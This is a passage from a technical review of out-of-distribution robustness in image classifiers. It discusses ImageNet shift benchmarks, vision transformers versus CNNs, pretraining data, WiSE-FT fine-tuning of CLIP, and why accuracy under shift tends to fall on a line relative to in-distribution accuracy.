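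The score subtracts each model's error on unshifted images, but it still partly depends on ID accuracy, because the drop that the trend predicts varies with accuracy. DeiT3's score improves from 0.747 for the small version to 0.574 for the large one, and *CNS-Bench* attributes part of this to the larger models' higher ID accuracy. ID accuracy does not explain every difference, though, since DeiT3-B/16 scores better than ConvNeXt-B despite being less accurate on ImageNet.

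The ranking also depends on the type and strength of the shift. In the cartoon style, the models ranked in the same order at every strength. In the painting style, ViT lost the least accuracy at low strength but did worse than other models at high strength. ConvNeXt's failures were concentrated at medium strength, while DeiT3's built up gradually. An average over strengths hides these changes in ranking, as does a test set with a single fixed degree of shift, like most in the 2020 testbed. The generated shifts may also be milder than real ones. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs of ten kinds of object was more accurate on generated snow, rain and fog than on real photographs of the same weather, although the real photographs also differed in other ways, such as image quality.

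### Is attention the cause?

Self-attention lets a transformer use the whole image at once, which might help when part of an object is hidden or its surroundings change. Paul and Chen tested this by covering random squares of the image. With half of each image covered, the accuracy of BiT, a convolutional network, fell from 79 to 52 percent, while that of ViT, a transformer, fell from 83 to 60.4 percent. ViT lost fewer percentage points, but both losses are about 1.2 on the logit scale, so the difference is roughly what we would expect from ViT's higher starting accuracy.

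They also compared a plain ResNet-50 with convolutional networks that include some form of attention, and found that attention almost always helped, though the figures are less clear. An EfficientNetV2 with a small attention module scored 7.4 percent on ImageNet-A and 32.7 on ImageNet-R, compared with 6.4 and 26.1 for a ViT-S/16 with more parameters. A ResNet-18 with another kind of attention did worse than the plain ResNet-50 on both datasets. These networks also had different training recipes and probably different ID accuracies, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention.

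Pinto and colleagues tested whether transformers have the weaknesses that attention is supposed to prevent. They fine-tuned transformers and convolutional networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. Nearly all networks of both kinds relied on the digit, the easier cue, and ignored the photograph. When the team randomly replaced the photographs, accuracy stayed above 99 percent for every network except ViT-L/16, which fell to 95.7 percent. When they replaced the digits, accuracy dropped to about 50 percent, which is chance.

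Another test placed ImageNet objects on backgrounds taken from other classes. ConvNeXt-B classified 90.4 percent of these images correctly, ViT-B/16 88.0 and Swin-B 86.5, while the older BiT networks scored between 75 and 80. ConvNeXt also lost the least accuracy when a background from the wrong class replaced one from the right class. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, ViT-L/16 was the best at recognising the shape, with 47.2 percent, but ViT-B/16 (30.8) was level with ConvNeXt-B (30.6), and Swin-B scored 27.0. Since not all the transformers did better, this suggests that attention itself does not remove the bias towards texture.

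Vision transformers may not depend much on long-range attention. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues limited each patch's attention to its neighbours in a trained ViT, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images declined only gradually. Removing the same number of connections at random did more harm in most cases. They did not repeat this test on shifted images.

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes Bai and colleagues' claim that attention makes transformers more robust. It tests convolutional networks that have no attention but share other features with transformers, such as cutting the image into patches at the start, using larger filters, and having fewer activation and normalisation layers. The paper concludes that several of these design choices improve robustness without attention. The ConvNeXt results are consistent with this, although Pinto and colleagues caution that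 such networks differ in too many ways to tell which choice is responsible.

In a 2026 experiment, Ponnock compared three ways of training small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. Two of them used a teacher, another small vision transformer that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images from the same classes. One group of students started from the teacher's weights and fine-tuned them. Another started from random weights and learned to copy the teacher's attention weights in every layer while learning to classify. A third trained from scratch with no teacher. Ponnock tested them on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2, comparing both finished models and checkpoints with equal ID accuracy.

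The copying students matched the teacher's attention almost exactly. They were about 97 times closer to it than the fine-tuned students, by a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. When training stopped as validation accuracy seemed to level off, the copying students kept a smaller share of their accuracy under shift, by 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points. After the full 300 epochs, this gap shrank to between 0.1 and 1.1 points, although the attention patterns had hardly changed. Nearly the same attention patterns therefore went with different levels of robustness, depending on how long the rest of the network had trained.

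Ponnock then added a penalty that pushed different patches to attend to different places. The strongest version changed how much attention varied across patches by half the difference between the copying and fine-tuned students, but had no detectable effect on robustness at equal ID accuracy. With only three training runs per setting, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points.

Copying attention still seems to have helped compared with having no teacher. The copying student that stopped earliest had 82.5 percent ID accuracy and kept 43.7 percent of it under shift, averaged over the four test sets. The students trained from scratch had about 85 percent ID accuracy and kept about 42 percent. This share normally rises with accuracy, so the copying student would have been expected to keep less. Its advantage came entirely from renditions and sketches. It was about level with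 the students trained from scratch on ImageNetV2 and slightly behind them on ImageNet-A.

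## How much does extra training data help?

Training on more images is the only intervention in the 2020 testbed that lifted highly accurate models above the trend on several natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, only some training datasets produced a gain, and it was only one or two points. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet can remove even this small gain. The gains on paintings and cartoons are far larger, but the extra data may have contained the same kinds of picture as those tests.

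### Gains by source

Most of the testbed's 30 models with extra data went through two stages. Their makers pretrained them on a large collection and then fine-tuned them on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. Taori and colleagues found these results on ImageNetV2:

| Extra data | Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | ResNet-152 | 76.2 | +2.1 |
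| A billion Instagram images | Four ResNeXt-101s of different widths | 82.7 to 85.4 | +1.3 to +1.6 |
| 300 million JFT images | EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent | 88.3 | +1.1 |
| 300 million JFT images | ResNet-101 | 79.2 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-21k, about 14 million images | Five enlarged ResNets (BiT) | 80.4 to 85.2 | −1.35 to −0.3 |

The ResNet-152 with the highest ρ in the table is 2.1 points less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary ResNet-152, whose ρ is 0.3. The two are about equally accurate on ImageNetV2, with the ordinary network perhaps half a point ahead.

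The Instagram gains are more convincing because they recur across networks. The testbed includes five other networks, from ResNet-18 to ResNeXt-101, trained on Instagram images by a different method, along with a plain version of each. The Instagram version had a higher ρ in all five pairs, by 1.5 points on average. When the extra images came from YFCC's Flickr photographs instead, the same five architectures also gained in every pair, but by only 0.8 points on average. By comparison, the average change from anti-aliasing was −0.01 across 27 pairs.

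Even with Instagram data, most of the gain on ImageNetV2 comes from higher ImageNet accuracy. Pretraining on Instagram raised one ResNeXt-101 from 79.3 to 82.7 percent on ImageNet. The trend predicts that this increase alone would add about 4 points on ImageNetV2. The rise in ρ from −0.3 to 1.6 adds about 2 more.

These 2 points required far more training data. Instagram supplied nearly 800 times as many images as ImageNet's training set contains. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent used over 200 times as many to cut its expected drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Taori and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would probably take new algorithms and a better understanding of how training data affects robustness.

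The number of extra images does not explain the differences between the rows. The ResNet-101 trained on JFT stayed on the line despite 300 million extra images, while the ResNet-152 rose furthest above it with part of the full ImageNet, which has only about 14 million images in total. The rows also differ in architecture, labels and training method, so the table cannot show which property of the data matters.

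### Smaller samples of ImageNet

Taori and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of quantity by shrinking ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50s on random samples containing 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the training images, the smallest of which had about 40 images per class. In a second experiment they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes, and compared all the networks on the 125 classes they had in common. Accuracy changed in both experiments, but the networks stayed on the trend line, so their effective robustness did not change.

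Training on a random half of ImageNet changes the amount of data but not its variety, because the half comes from the same websites, search terms and filters as the whole. Removing classes changes which objects appear in the training images, but not how people photographed them. Instagram images differ from ImageNet in both amount and kind, and neither experiment reproduces the difference in kind.

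Taori and colleagues also caution that all their samples were smaller than ImageNet, and that extra images might start to improve robustness only when accuracy on the original distribution is close to its maximum. The experiments are good evidence that more of the same data does not help at this scale, but they don't show what more varied data would do.

### Data, model size and resolution

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied pretraining datasets of ImageNet's size and larger. They pretrained networks on 1 million to 13 million images from ImageNet-21k, and on samples of JFT, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They tried several training lengths for each amount of data, because larger datasets usually need longer training. They used two networks, ResNet-50 and the deeper, three times wider ResNet-101x3.

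With the larger network, ResNet-101x3, going from 1 million images and 112,000 training steps to 13 million images and ten times as many steps cut OOD error by 20 to 30 percent of its original value on most test sets. The gains were smallest on the YouTube video frames. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3 cut error by 5 to 20 percent. Network size and training interact, since long training on less than the full ImageNet-21k sometimes made the larger network worse, probably through overfitting.

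Djolonga and colleagues measured these reductions in raw error and did not compute effective robustness. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, a drop in ID error from 25 to 20 percent predicts a drop in ImageNetV2 error from 37.0 to 31.4 percent, which is a 15 percent relative reduction with no change in effective robustness. Djolonga and colleagues do report that scaling up improved ImageNet accuracy only marginally compared with OOD accuracy, which suggests a gain beyond the trend, but they give no figure for it.

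They also found that the link between robustness and transfer performance largely disappeared after adjusting for ID accuracy. Across 39 existing models, average robustness had a correlation of 0.73 with transfer performance, meaning accuracy on 19 other tasks after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of each. The correlation fell to 0.12 after they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score.

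SI-Score is a synthetic test built to find out what larger networks and datasets improve. It pastes 614 objects onto 867 backgrounds and varies the object's size, position or rotation one at a time. With more pretraining data, accuracy became more even across positions, angles and sizes, and among sizes it improved most for small objects. The effect was stronger in the larger network.

Image resolution also mattered. Networks are usually trained on random crops, which tend to enlarge the object, but tested on a fixed central crop, so the same object appears at different sizes. Testing at a higher resolution reduces this mismatch, and a method called FixRes also briefly fine-tunes the network on images prepared as they will be at test time. Both helped substantially on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, slightly on ImageNetV2 and hardly at all on ImageNet-C. The reported gains are somewhat optimistic,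 because Djolonga and colleagues picked the best of eight resolutions using the OOD test images.

The 2020 testbed suggests that FixRes raises ImageNet accuracy without raising robustness on ImageNetV2. With FixRes, a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0 to 79.0 percent while its ρ fell from 0.0 to −0.7. The ρ also fell by 0.2 points for PNASNet and 0.3 points for the widest Instagram ResNeXt. The BiT networks use a similar adjustment, so part of their negative ρ may come from their fine-tuning recipe rather than from ImageNet-21k.

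### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Researchers usually measure a network only once, after training. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took BiT networks pretrained on JFT, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and measured ρ on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet after every pass through the fine-tuning data. The pretrained networks rose well above the line partway through fine-tuning and then fell back, while networks that started from random weights never rose noticeably above it. By the end of fine-tuning, the pretrained networks' ρ had disappeared on ImageNetV2, but some remained on the other two sets.

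Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining data gave a higher peak. When models were fine-tuned on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a larger random sample of JFT raised the peak, up to a plateau, whereas the ImageNet samples had no effect, possibly because JFT brought in images from a different distribution. An extra round of training on standard ImageNet before the final fine-tuning lowered the peak by about a point. Changing the learning rate or the loss function, or training only the last layer instead of the whole network, made little difference.

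Every model in the testbed had misclassified the same 4.8 percent of ImageNet's validation images. At its peak, the best network correctly classified about a tenth of them. These 237 images came from 198 classes, and the researchers found no pattern in them.

Stopping training when ρ peaks would give a less accurate network, because accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted images kept rising as ρ fell. The network at the peak has a higher ρ than the finished one, but it labels fewer shifted images correctly, so its τ relative to the finished network is negative.

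Andreassen and colleagues looked for ways to keep the robustness and still reach high accuracy. One idea was that the network forgets what it learned in pretraining, so they mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning of a ResNet-18. Accuracy on the pretraining task stayed at 63 percent, whereas it fell from 69 to 39 percent without the mixing, but ρ did not improve. Neither keeping the original class labels during fine-tuning nor changing the order of easy and hard examples helped.

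### Averaging the weights before and after

A method that works better needs a network that can classify before any fine-tuning. CLIP can, because its training on captions taught it to match images with text. It compares an image with phrases such as "a photo of a lemon" and picks the closest match, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged its weights from before and after:

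θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

θ₀ and θ₁ are the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The method, WiSE-FT, produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights normally gives a network that does no better than chance. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and accuracy stays high along the straight path between the two sets of weights.

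These results are for a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, in percent. The last column uses the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896. The three fine-tuned versions are more accurate than any standard model in the testbed, so their values in that column are extrapolations.

| Version | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
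|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 5.8 |
| Only the final classifier fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 0.3 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | −0.1 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 1.8 |

Fine-tuning brought CLIP back to the trend line on ImageNetV2, as it had done with the JFT networks. It also lowered CLIP's accuracy on the other four test sets by up to 12 points. WiSE-FT was more accurate than the fine-tuned network on all six test sets, so its ρ and τ are both positive, which was true of few interventions in the 2020 testbed. But its ρ on ImageNetV2 was only about a third of the zero-shot model's.

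WiSE-FT also makes tuning less risky. With ordinary fine-tuning, two learning rates gave accuracies within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart under shift, so someone comparing only ImageNet accuracy could not have known which was better under shift. The method also works on models that weren't trained on captions. For a vision transformer pretrained on JFT, whose classes the team matched to ImageNet's by hand, averaging gained 2.2 points under shift and lost at most 0.2 points on ImageNet.

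Other researchers first fine-tune only the final classifier and then the whole network, so that the pretrained features change less. Protecting the features may not always help. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies on images from several domains, such as infographics and quick drawings. Training only a final classifier gave the lowest OOD score, 61 percent, and fine-tuning everything gave the highest, 73 percent. The other five strategies scored similarly to each other. The CLIP table shows the reverse order. The two results may not conflict, because these scores are not adjusted for ID accuracy and a network adapted to infographics has more to learn than one adapted to photographs.

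### When the extra data resembles the test

The largest gain from extra data in the 2020 testbed was on ImageNet-R, where one model reached a ρ of 29.1 points. The models far above the line were the Instagram networks and EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent.

ImageNet's makers excluded renditions, but Instagram has many, and Hendrycks and colleagues saw no reason to think that the Instagram training data left them out. In their tests, Instagram pretraining cut a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5 to 24.2 percent. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k, which was collected in a more controlled way, cut its error only from 63.9 to 62.8 percent, about the same improvement as on ordinary photographs of the same classes (7.9 to 7.0 percent).

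This comparison fits the suspicion that the Instagram networks had already learned from drawings, but does not prove it, because the two networks differ in architecture and the Instagram set is many times larger than ImageNet-21k. Taori and colleagues asked the makers of the Instagram dataset how many renditions it contains, but had not received an answer by publication. They could say only that the gain reflects something between what a network learns from a large collection that includes renditions and what it learns from one that has almost none. The 2024 experiment on single-domain web images, described earlier, makes the first more plausible, since CLIP models that had seen only photographs lost most of their advantage on renditions.

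Why the network can label cartoons hardly matters to someone who just needs them labeled, but it helps predict how the network will do on other images. If the gain comes from having seen drawings, it is weak evidence of how the network will handle pictures that are rare on Instagram, such as medical scans.

### Image-text models and the choice of test set

Zero-shot CLIP has larger gains on ImageNetV2 than any earlier model, losing about 6 points where most ImageNet models lose about 12. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested whether captions were responsible for the gains. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images and trained one network on the captions and another on the class labels of the same images. Both followed the same trend. They then pretrained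 a network on 15 million YFCC images without any text and fine-tuned it on the roughly 11 percent whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent under shift, close to the 37.9 and 19.9 percent of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Changes to the loss and to the phrases used at test time did not explain the gains either. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training images, and that captions help mainly by making such images easy to collect. Andreassen and colleagues also found a hint of this, since a JFT network trained without captions matched zero-shot CLIP's ρ, though with about 5 points less ImageNet accuracy.

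Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, questioned whether these models are more robust. ImageNet accuracy is ID accuracy only for a model trained on ImageNet. When they used ImageNet as the ID test set, models trained on YFCC appeared more robust, but when they used held-out YFCC images instead, the ImageNet models did. They therefore predicted OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, with logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b. The average ρ of the YFCC models fell from 2.6 to 0.8 points, and that of models trained on 15 million images from LAION, a public web collection, fell from 6.0 to 0.0. Part of this reduction is expected because they fitted the plane to the same models they were judging, whereas Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to standard models. CLIP models from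 other groups are a better check because they weren't used in the fit. The average for those trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. Where the method can be applied, the apparent robustness is mostly explained by training on a distribution that covers more of the test. The method requires knowing what each model trained on, so nobody can apply it to models with private training data, including OpenAI's CLIP.

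### How large the gaps are now

Recent results for CLIP's mid-sized ViT-B/16 show the same pattern as the 2021 ones. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports these accuracies in percent. FLYP fine-tunes CLIP by matching images with text, as in its original training.

| Version | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.6 | 50.1 |
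| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 65.6 | 36.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 73.0 | 49.6 | 71.4 | 48.1 |

Only the ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch scores are directly comparable with the first column, because those test sets have the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have only 200. With WiSE-FT, the model's accuracy is 9.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and 30.9 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch. On the line fitted by Andreassen and colleagues, a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would lose 10.6 points on ImageNetV2, so the combination of CLIP's data and careful fine-tuning removes about a ninth of the expected drop, close to the eighth that EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent removed in 2020.

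Larger models do better. The ViT-L/14 with WiSE-FT loses 7.3 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 22.1 on sketches, and its ImageNetV2 drop is about a fifth smaller than expected. Some of the remaining ImageNetV2 drop comes from harder and mislabelled images, so no model is likely to eliminate it under the usual scoring. There is more room for improvement on sketches.

Developers are still raising these scores with larger models and datasets. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) trains networks with two billion parameters on very large datasets, then transfers what they learned to smaller networks. It reports the best results to date on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and a gain of 0.25 points in zero-shot ImageNet accuracy over earlier models. It also reports that better zero-shot scores did not always come with better results on its developers' internal image-retrieval tests.

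## Why do models fall on a line, and when do they not?

Standard models on ImageNetV2 lie close to a single curve of OOD against ID accuracy, well below the line of equal accuracy. The standard theory of distribution shift does not predict this trend. It bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a distance between the two distributions, and for most real shifts that distance is so large that the bound allows almost any OOD accuracy at a given ID accuracy. Researchers have explained the trend in two ways, by the geometry of the data and by the similarity of the models' mistakes. Each explanation implies conditions under which the trend should fail, and it does fail on some datasets.

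### How far the trend extends

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models on five datasets and compared ID with OOD accuracy on a probit scale. These are some of their fits:

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
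| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam animal photographs, after ImageNet pretraining | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam animal photographs, from scratch | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

A wide range of accuracies raises r² by itself, and the CIFAR-10 models range from weak to very strong. But methods with little in common lie on the same line, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, kernel machines, random forests and deep networks. Networks stay on the line throughout training, and so do networks trained on 1 to 80 percent of CIFAR-10.

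Pretraining on ImageNet moved models off the line on only some tasks. Fine-tuned networks were more accurate on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images but stayed on the old line. On the camera-trap photographs they followed a different line, which also depended on how strongly training penalized large weights. Miller and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help a network handle a new camera angle, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly above.

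ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the original and new test sets but still below it. Because these networks had not trained on CIFAR-10, they had no training advantage on its original test set. Their smaller drop in accuracy suggests that part of the usual drop comes from fitting the ID data, and the rest from harder images in the new sets.

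### A line from two clouds of points

Miller and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model in which the line appears. Suppose an image is a list of d numbers x, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The images of one class scatter around a mean μ and those of the other around −μ, with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, so it is right when y(θ·x) is positive. That quantity has a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, which gives the accuracy

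acc(θ) = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit, Φ⁻¹, reverses it.

Now let the shift turn the mean into αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation into γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Putting these into the formula gives the OOD accuracy acc′:

Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how far the random direction Δ happens to point along the classifier's weights. In d dimensions, that component is typically about 1/√d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the second term is no larger than

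(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with α/γ = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and 100,000 dimensions. An ID accuracy of 95 percent has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.15, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 87.5 percent. In the same way, an ID accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 72.2 percent. If σ is 1, the second term moves the 87.5 percent by less than 0.1 percentage points in 95 percent of cases. With only 100 dimensions, it could move it by almost 3 points.

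The training method affects this equation only through θ. A different loss, a longer run or more images of the same kind changes θ and therefore ID accuracy, and OOD accuracy follows along the line. A classifier rises above the line only if θ points partly along Δ. If the cosine of the angle between them were 0.3, the second term would add 0.15, and the classifier with 95 percent ID accuracy would reach 90.3 percent OOD accuracy instead of 87.5, an effective robustness ρ of 2.8 points. A cosine of 0.3 will not arise by chance in 100,000 dimensions, so the method has to bring in information about the shift. Training data from elsewhere can provide it, and so can an augmentation whose distortions resemble the shift, which may be why texture changes help on renditions and not on ImageNetV2.

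The model is far simpler than classifying photographs. It has two classes and linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in the simulation. Its line always maps 50 percent accuracy to 50 percent, whereas the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 maps 50 percent to about 38. Miller and colleagues present the model as a starting point for a theory. It is useful mainly because it makes a prediction they could test, described below.

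A model can also be above the line without being useful. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a classifier with random guessing produces models above the trend. Suppose random guesses replace half the answers of ResNet-152, which scores 78.3 percent on ImageNet and 67.0 percent on ImageNetV2. The mixture scores about 39.2 and 33.5 percent. Andreassen and colleagues' line predicts 29.0 percent on ImageNetV2 at that ImageNet accuracy, so the mixture's effective robustness ρ is 4.5 points, more than twice the best value for any fine-tuned network in the 2020 testbed. Its relative robustness τ is about −33 points.

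### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, look for an explanation in the models instead of the data. They find that stronger models get right most of the images that weaker models get right, plus others, a property they call dominance. If two classifiers with accuracies of 70 and 80 percent made independent errors, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 14 percent of images. Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9 percent for every pair and below 5 percent for about three quarters of pairs.

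Suppose dominance is perfect and three models score 60, 70 and 80 percent. The middle model's lead over the weakest comes from one slice of images, and the best model's lead over the middle one from another. Each slice can grow or shrink on a new test set. If both change by the same factor, the three models still lie on a straight line, and if the factors differ moderately, the line bends a little. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the share of images on which a given combination of three models is right changed by a factor between 0.69 and 1.38, to within one percentage point. Mania and Sra prove that, for that amount of change, the middle model can be at most 5.5 percentage points from the line through the other two.

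Neither condition is enough on its own. If the three models made independent errors, the same amount of shift could give them OOD accuracies of 64.6, 57.3 and 82.6 percent, putting the middle model 16 points below the line. If dominance were perfect but the shift had no limit, they could score 50, 90 and 90 percent.

The guarantee is much looser than the observed fit. Over the range of accuracies that Mania and Sra studied, from 21 to 83 percent, it allows a model to be almost 11 points from a single straight line. It also assumes that the models are similar, which leaves open why such different methods make the same mistakes. But it does show that a robust model would have to correctly label many images that more accurate models get wrong. The JFT networks that Andreassen and colleagues examined partway through fine-tuning did some of this, since at their peak they recognised images that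 every model in the testbed had missed.

### Three places where the line fails

Dominance also explains the bend in the ImageNet-A plot at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the network whose errors define that test set. Suppose dominance is perfect and ResNet-50 is right on 90 percent of ordinary images in the same classes. A model with 85 percent accuracy is right only on images that ResNet-50 also gets right. The filter has removed all of those, so the model scores zero. A model with 92 percent accuracy gets 20 percent of the remaining images right. Each point above 90 therefore adds 10 points on the filtered set, close to the 8 or more that Taori and colleagues measured. In the Gaussian model, this filtering corresponds to an adversary who chooses Δ after seeing the classifiers, and Miller and colleagues note that the line can then disappear.

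It is less obvious why the line fails for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, where r² is only 0.44. The noise is simple to describe, and fog gives 0.990. A possible cause, based on the Gaussian model, is that real images vary much more in some directions than in others, while the noise is equally strong in all of them. A classifier's accuracy depends on the variance along its weights. Take two classifiers with weights of length 1 and 95 percent ID accuracy. One relies on a direction with a strong signal (θ·μ = 1.645) and variance 1, and the other on a direction with a tenth of the signal and variance 0.01. Adding noise of variance 1 in every direction lowers the first to 87.8 percent and the second to 56.5. ID accuracy cannot predict this difference. If the noise varied across directions as the images do, it would rescale both variances by the same factor and the line would return.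 Miller and colleagues tested this with noise that had the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, and r² rose to 0.93.

This is the best evidence for the theory, but the theory explains only part of the pattern. For every corruption, models fell closer to a line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why.

On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals, models hardly fall on a line at all. Models with 95 percent ID accuracy ranged from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent on the new hospital's slides. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor ImageNet pretraining removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue. If some networks use stain colour as a cue and others ignore it, the shift lies along a direction in which the networks differ, and the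 second term of the equation is no longer small. Another possible cause is that many patches come from the same slide and look alike. Miller and colleagues imitated this in CIFAR-10 by replacing the images with altered copies of a few originals. Doing this to the test images increased the scatter much more than doing it to the training images. Some of the spread on Camelyon17 may therefore arise because the test set has fewer independent examples than its size suggests.

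### Can higher ID accuracy do harm?

The failures above weaken the trend but do not reverse it. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) looked for reversals on a larger scale in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 ImageNet-pretrained networks from nine architectures and compared accuracies on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Only some pairs showed a clear rising line. On others, models with almost the same ID accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy, all models failed on the new data, or the points showed no clear pattern. OOD accuracy never fell systematically as ID accuracy rose.

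They concluded that maximising ID accuracy is still a good strategy. ID accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy among the measures available from a single dataset, and adding the others, including calibration, resistance to attacks and accuracy under corruptions, improved the prediction little. Accuracy on another shifted dataset was an even better predictor.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, replied that such studies miss reversals because of how they choose models. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every group that shared a starting network, OOD accuracy fell slightly as ID accuracy rose. The pattern was faint because ID accuracy hardly varied.

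To widen the range, they trained 24 copies of the last layer at once with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · Σₓ Σ_{i<j} ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

Here h is the frozen network's output for image x, and gᵢ is the i-th copy of the last layer. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) shows which features copy i relies on, so the term is large when two copies rely on the same features. The resulting classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies. In many plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

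When Teney and colleagues plotted only ordinary models trained for ten epochs, with all ten starting networks in one plot, the falling pattern disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported for some pairs. The usual design, which trains every model to its best ID accuracy and then compares architectures, shows only a small part of what is possible.

Their explanation, which also motivates invariant risk minimisation, is that a misleading cue can raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. They prove this for linear regression, where adding one such feature lowers the ID loss and raises the OOD loss if the shift is large enough. They expect a rising line under mild shifts such as ImageNetV2, a scatter under larger shifts, and a falling line under still larger ones.

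It is unclear how often this happens, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. They found reversals of varying strength on four of five further datasets, but one of these was Waterbirds, whose backgrounds are misleading by design. On Camelyon17, the best published methods beat their models on both ID and OOD accuracy, so the trade-off is not a hard limit. Reversals are also difficult to exploit, because finding which of the models with lower ID accuracy does better OOD requires shifted images.

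The results contradict Wenzel and colleagues' general advice more than Miller and colleagues' conjecture, which covered only particular shifts and models trained in the ordinary way on ID data. In the same paper, Miller and colleagues said that researchers should not work only on ID accuracy.

### Is a clean line a sign of a bad test?

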